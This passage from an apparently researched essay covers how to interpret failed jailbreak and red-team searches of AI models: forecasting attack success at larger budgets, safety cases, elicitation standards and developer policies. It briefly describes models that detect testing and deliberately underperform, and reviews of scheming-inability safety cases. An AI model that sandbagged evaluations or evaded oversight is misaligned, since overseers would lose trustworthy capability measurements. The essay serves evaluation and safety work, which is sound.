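Tests can also share a hidden cause of failure. Kaur notes that a model may detect that someone is testing it and deliberately underperform. The results of ten thousand tests would then all depend on whether the model noticed, and would provide far less information than ten thousand independent tests.

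### From a small budget to a large one

An evaluator who can make only 100 tries per request may want to estimate the success rate at 1,000. If a request works with known probability r on each try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − r)^K, but r varies enormously between requests. Suppose one forbidden request works on 10% of tries and another on 0.01%. After 100 tries at each, the first has almost certainly worked and the second has had a 1% chance of working, so the average chance of success is about 50%. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula would give 99%. An evaluator who saw no success on the second request and set its rate to zero would predict 50% for any larger number of tries, although 10,000 tries would bring the true average to about 82%.

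Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average over many requests improves much more slowly, because the easy requests soon succeed and the remaining shortfall from 100% success depends on the hard ones. When a benchmark contains enough very hard requests, the shortfall after k tries follows a power law, k^(−b). Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the budget. Without very hard requests to slow the average, the shortfall shrank faster than a power law.

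In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this to predict success at a large budget N from success S(n) at a small one:

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues estimate α from how unevenly the successes are spread across requests. If 70% of requests have worked after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 88% after 1,000. They tested this method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two graders. Its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate. The simpler method's predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 comparisons. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken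 it by 15 tries, so a ranking from a small test may not hold for a large one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues go further by using information that an ordinary test discards. A query that gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and they measure that chance for every query. They then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous queries to larger tests, assuming that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the method predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. An evaluator could therefore see no harmful answers in the small test and still expect some in the large one.

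Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In their broader tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who has seen no failures would otherwise have little evidence for estimating the risk.

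One known way these methods fail is by fitting a curve to too little data. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few extremely hard targets barely affect the early results but dominate the later ones, so extending a straight line through the early results can give a wrong prediction. The paper suggests spending more of the budget on the hardest targets. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only approximate, because its exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. Biroli's alternative predicted results at 10,000 tries from 100 or fewer, though only on open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

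A larger budget also makes a false success more likely. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, 100 tries will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated forbidden requests without changing them. A check that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%. A better grader gave 50%, and an informal review by hand gave 42%.

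The most serious limit of all this work is that it assumes independent tries. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that use the results of earlier tries, Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their queries or users who behave differently from the test set. The forecasts are useful for a chatbot with millions of ordinary users and for an attacker who sends variations without learning from the results, but for a skilled attacker they are closer to a minimum estimate of the risk.

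### Choosing a starting probability

An evaluator can't measure p directly and has to estimate it from a reference class, a set of similar cases with known outcomes. Winkler and colleagues use a medical example to show how much the reference class matters. A new dye for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old dye caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and if the new one is probably similar, the limit falls to 0.11%.

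For a new image defence with no proof behind it, the 2018 study that got past seven of nine defences suggests a starting estimate of about 78% that a working attack exists. Adversarial training would belong in a different reference class, since it has survived years of attacks. Counting only published breaks would make the estimate too high, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples, and there is no rule for where to stop narrowing. It is probably best to try two or three reasonable classes and see how much the estimates differ.

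p also depends on how the claim is worded. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so p should be close to 1 for the claim that no such jailbreak exists at any price. If p is 99%, a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding a jailbreak lowers the estimate that one exists only to 91%. For the claim that no jailbreak costs less than $10,000 to find, p might reasonably be much lower for the best-defended models, and the same failed search could lower the estimate considerably more.

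### How a finding goes out of date

A failed search covers the methods, the access and the model of its time. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that some change makes an attack possible that the old search could not have found. If h is that yearly chance and q the probability right after the search, then after t years the probability is

1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)^t

If a correct finding of infeasibility has a 30% chance of failing each year, a 9% chance of an attack just after the search rises to 36% after one year and 55% after two. The 30% is only an illustration, and the right figure must vary a great deal between fields. The reversals described earlier took from about a month, for automated attacks on Vicuna, to about nineteen months, for images that transfer between open models. These cases all ended in reversal, so they show how quickly a finding can fail but can't be used to estimate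 how often findings fail.

The age of a failed search is a poor guide to its value as evidence, because that value tends to fall in jumps. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, every attacker gains white-box access at once, and an earlier failed black-box search loses most of its value. An update to a hosted model can add a weakness or remove one. Evaluators' rules of thumb also go out of date, as AISI found with the habit of stopping hacking tests early. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) asks for evidence that is recent and reproducible, on the grounds that nobody can list every hazard of an AI system before it is in use.

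A finding can regain its value if somebody repeats the search with current methods and fails again. The original team can make this much easier by keeping its test cases and controls.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A defender can think an attack unlikely and still be right to guard against it. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm of size L, it is worthwhile on average when

P × L > C

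where P is the probability of the harm that the safeguard would prevent. If the harm is 20 times as large as the cost, the threshold for P is 5%.

P is smaller than the probability that an attack exists, because somebody also has to find and use the attack, and the safeguard has to stop it. Say the bank is considering a filter that costs $50,000 a year, a leak would cost it $1 million, a thief has a 20% chance of finding and using any attack that exists, and the filter would stop half of such thefts. After the weak search, which left an 89% chance that an attack exists, P is 8.9%, so the filter prevents $89,000 of expected losses and is worth buying. After the strong search, which left 47%, P is 4.7% and the filter is narrowly not worth it. (The strong search should also lower the 20%, since an attack that good testers missed is harder for a thief to find.)

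If a leak would cost $10 million instead, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and the bank should buy the filter in both cases. To justify going without it, a failed search would have to lower the probability of an attack from 90% to 5%, which requires a w above 99.4%. Hardly any search of a chatbot could support such a figure. The more severe the harm, the less a failed search can justify dropping a safeguard, though it may still help the bank choose between safeguards. C also has to include the legitimate requests that the filter would block. Otherwise, the rule would approve almost any precaution against a large enough disaster.

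### If p and w are guesses

One might object that this calculation relies on a guess. The bank's 90% is an opinion, and someone who doesn't want to buy the filter can choose a lower number.

Wrong guesses matter less if the bank tries a range of values. Suppose its staff disagree about whether p is 50% or 90% and whether w is 10% or 50%. The probability that an attack exists then lies between 33% and 89%. If a thief would use the attack 40% of the time and the filter would stop half of the thefts, P lies between 6.7% and 18%. Every value in that range is above the 5% threshold, so the staff can buy the filter without agreeing on p and w. When the range includes the threshold, they know which number to study further. Writing down p and w before the search also makes it harder to adjust them afterwards.

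Unknown kinds of attack are a more serious difficulty. Positive controls can only measure how well a search finds attacks that somebody already knows how to build. One can allow for the rest by splitting w in two:

w = c × s

Here c is the probability that the attack, if it exists, is of a kind the search could find, and s is the chance of finding it in that case. Controls give an estimate of s. If c is 60%, even a flawless search has a w of 60%, and a 90% belief that an attack exists falls only to 78%. More testing of the same kind cannot lower that figure further.

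Stone and colleagues did something like this for the almost six days after the Air France crash when aircraft found no floating debris. Their model implied that the crews should have seen some, so the team assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us". That capped w at 30%. The 70% was subjective, but leaving it out would have meant assuming there was no chance of such a failure, which was surely worse.

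Earlier reversals help somewhat in choosing c. Many, including those involving Vicuna and HAWK, needed no new kind of attack. Their weak point was s, which controls could have exposed. But no amount of testing at a fixed percentage would have revealed the mistake in the claim that poisoning requires a share of the training data. Evaluators can collect such cases for their own field and count how many breaks fell outside what earlier testers had tried, though the count will miss any kind of attack that nobody has found yet.

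Other evidence can lower p directly instead of raising w. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities they would need to scheme against their developers. The reviewers object that the company relied almost entirely on tests of behaviour. They note that engineers in older fields use several types of evidence to support a claim that a dangerous failure cannot happen, including formal analysis, the reasoning behind the design and operating experience. For the bank, restricting the assistant to the logged-in customer's record would lower p, even for attacks that the testers could not think of.

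## How developers and governments act on negative findings

Evaluators estimate the likelihood of an attack to help developers and governments decide whether to release, restrict or regulate a system. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, companies support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the practice emerged after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that a design followed fixed rules, so they had little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed.

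A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics say safety cases can create a false sense of security because good ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

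### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it could not cause a catastrophe even if someone removed all its restrictions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and list six premises:

1. A red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
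2. The team has designed safe substitute tasks, and a model that fails them could not cause the harm in those ways.
3. The model fails the tasks even after training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the model.

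For example, a developer might worry that terrorists will use a chatbot as an adviser on biological weapons. The red team could test whether the chatbot answers more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly, then train it on good answers and test it again. If it still fails, Clymer and colleagues count that as strong evidence that it can't answer them, at least using the methods in the training examples. But it can also fail because the training went wrong or included too few examples.

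The last premise fails if the testers missed an attack. No red team thinks of every attack, so Clymer and colleagues ask only that it be competitive with the people who might misuse the model. To show this, a developer has to work out who those people are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues worry most about scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, because testers will seldom find the best version.

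Other reversals would have disproved other premises. The 2024 hacking tests set reasonable tasks but failed to bring out the model's ability because they made it answer in a single reply. Claude Mythos Preview could not finish the industrial range, but a newer version did about two months later, so a claim that the model would remain unable to finish it would have been wrong.

Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities. The developer then needs a control argument, that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm it is capable of. This is another negative finding, about attacks on the safeguards, and it depends on the same premise about the red team.

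### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but can never show that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might succeed with a better prompt, more tools or further training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best it can do. A model can also learn from the material it is given, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills while attempting it.

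Barnett and Thiergart argued that a failure to find dangerous capabilities is more informative about misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could find, which may be much less than everything the model can do. If the testers are better at this than any likely attacker, their failure suggests that attackers would fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to retrain it, but these disappear if the developer publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, and that the tests of 2024 were extremely likely to miss important threats.

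Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic because a developer can also show a margin of safety. If a model cannot do even much easier versions of a dangerous task, a modest improvement in tools is unlikely to make it dangerous. Their example of a system with a large margin is GPT-2, the old model that served as an easy target for text attacks.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing a test cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, but they go too far in saying that it provides no strong evidence. Failure is strong evidence when the test would very probably have found the ability if the model had it, as is the case for a model as weak as GPT-2. Their argument is much more convincing when a model almost passes, as in many of the cases developers now have to decide.

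*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines how well tests supported Google DeepMind's claims about the limits of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth. The reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly at stealth on the tasks the company had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth it would need to cause harm in real use.

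There is now some evidence that testers can match or outperform a large group of attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its April to September bug bounties, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks of its biological weapons filters. The company aimed to match or exceed what all the participants found together, and it declared the goal met in October. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and people working for a bounty may be less capable than a government's team. Still, the comparison directly tests the assumption that testers can find the attacks that attackers would find, and few developers have published such a test.

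A developer can tell outside testers things that they could not find by testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. An automated review of the model's reasoning also suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

### How long a margin lasts

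A margin has to last until the next test. Suppose a developer tests its best model every six months and assumes that any model it releases in between is also safe. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Over six months, the length would grow by a factor of

2^(6 / 4.7) ≈ 2.4

If the developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 20-hour tasks, the margin is large enough only if the tested model fails at all tasks longer than about 8 hours. The best models that spring exceeded the trend, so a cautious developer would want a larger margin.

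Developers have found safety margins hard to measure. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy mentioned a sixfold buffer for scaling up its models. According to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing testers. This should produce better tests, but each result has to remain valid for twice as long.

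Buhl and colleagues suggest basing how long a safety case stays valid on its safety margin rather than a fixed date. Their example includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once actual gains exceed this margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Their example also requires the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to stay below one in 10 million per year. Tests that find no way to cause such an event could never establish that alone, because by the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without one to be 95% confident. Most of the support would have to come from the system's design and from reasoning about how the harm could happen.

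### What the European code requires

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of the most powerful models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as those trained using more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, for example by recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

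A signatory whose tests find nothing has to show that it tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must be at least state of the art, minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities, and match what likely attackers could do. Suitable measures include giving the model more computing power per task, better tools and further training. A test like the 2024 hacking benchmark would presumably fail this standard today.

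The code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation and for gains in the model's ability after the test. They must update the risk report they submit to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders test the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions: the developer cannot find a qualified tester, or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. The second exemption seems risky when benchmarks are nearly saturated, as several hacking benchmarks were for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Similar scores also don't show that two models are equally hard to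 jailbreak.

### What developers have committed to

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July says a developer whose model could help novices make biological or chemical weapons should make a "strong argument" that releasing it will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it expects to meet the standard for these weapons but cannot guarantee it, and that it cannot commit to following all its recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of AI development.

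This is weaker than Anthropic's original promise, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and on 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

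The July policy requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Outside review is mandatory only if Anthropic has both concluded that a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and left information that readers need to judge the risk out of the public report. The first condition is a weakness because the company's own negative finding can remove its obligation to have anyone check that finding. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also demand a review, but it had not done so for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

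Outsiders have reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and disagreed with some of the conclusions. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer can therefore be right that a model is safe enough and still be too confident that it has not reached a given level of ability.

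OpenAI has acted before its tests were conclusive. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes how the company strengthened monitoring and security after preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Waiting for certainty would have delayed the added protections by those two weeks. Both companies had followed the same reasoning in 2025, when they applied protections because they could not rule out a danger.

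*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework in August. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR, work in a secure environment at the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI has since proposed requiring all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before training models past agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not yet specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

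### What a usable negative finding reports

These documents require developers to search hard, but readers also need to know how hard they searched. The table lists what a report of a failed search should contain. Some items come from published proposals, and others are inferences from cases where a negative finding was later overturned.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The system and version, the harm, and whether the claim is that no attack exists, that this search found none, or that attacks cost too much | Published for the system and the harm (Buhl and colleagues); the choice between claims is inferred |
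| Threat model | The attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources | Published (Clymer and colleagues; Barnett and Thiergart) |
| Search budget | Attempts, computing, money, hours and skills | Partly published: the European code asks for effort that matches likely attackers. Stating it in numbers is inferred from cases such as HAWK |
| Positive controls | How many known weaknesses the same search found | Inferred from the 2023 text attacks on Vicuna |
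| Success at each budget | Results after, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries | Inferred from hacking tests that stopped too early |
| Who searched | Their qualifications, their independence and what they could see | Published (Anthropic's policy; the European code) |
| Retest triggers | The date or events after which the finding lapses | Published in outline (Buhl and colleagues); some events are inferred |

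Two testers spent two weeks trying to get customers' addresses from the version of the bank's assistant in use on 1 March. They worked through the chat window, without knowing how the bank had set the assistant up. They sent 2,000 messages, 20 for each of 100 dummy customers, and got no addresses. In a copy of the assistant, they found six of the ten weaknesses a colleague had planted. The negative finding expires after six months, or sooner if the bank changes the model, adds a tool or hears of a new kind of attack. It does not cover attackers with more time or inside knowledge.

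A failure of the safeguard itself should also trigger a retest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed before. A successful test of a filter provides no evidence about requests that never pass through it, so someone has to keep checking that the filter is running.

A detailed report could help attackers, for example by revealing which methods nobody has tried, so a developer can give the sensitive details to an outside reviewer and publish the rest. In METR's November review, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed.

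Honest reporting can also put a developer at a disadvantage. A company that admits its testers found only six of ten planted weaknesses looks worse than a competitor that says only that it found no attacks. Regulators and customers can correct this by treating missing information as a bad sign. For instance, if a report includes no positive controls, such as planted weaknesses, they should assume that the search had little chance of finding anything.

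### Weak reassurance and unnecessary rules

A government that trusts a weak negative finding may do nothing until the harm occurs. Barnett and Thiergart say that a test can at best show the latest point at which somebody must act. Competitive pressure to release a model makes the problem worse by giving a developer a reason to stop searching for attacks once its results look good. The people harmed may have had no say in the decision.

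Governments can also regulate threats that never appear. In 2017, a legislator who had read about altered stop signs might have required every self-driving car to resist them. Manufacturers would have had to pay for adversarial training, which takes much more computing than ordinary training, and people could still have trapped the cars with traffic cones. Chatbot safeguards have drawbacks too. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing, according to Constantin, and Anthropic had to loosen its biology filters because they blocked so many harmless requests.

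Developers may never be able to remove a safeguard if they must first prove that no danger exists, because no search can prove that. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, in which someone would have to explain how the system could cause harm. Regulators would then give less weight to a threat that nobody can describe in detail. This approach could miss a new kind of attack, so it works better as a check on expensive rules than as a condition for taking any precaution.

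Regulators can also require less evidence for decisions that are easy to reverse. A developer who switches off a hosted chatbot's filter because of a negative finding can switch it back on if the finding turns out to be wrong. But nobody can recall a model's parameters after thousands of people have downloaded them, so a developer who wants to publish them should have to show a larger safety margin and assume that attackers will be able to retrain the model and use tools that don't exist yet.
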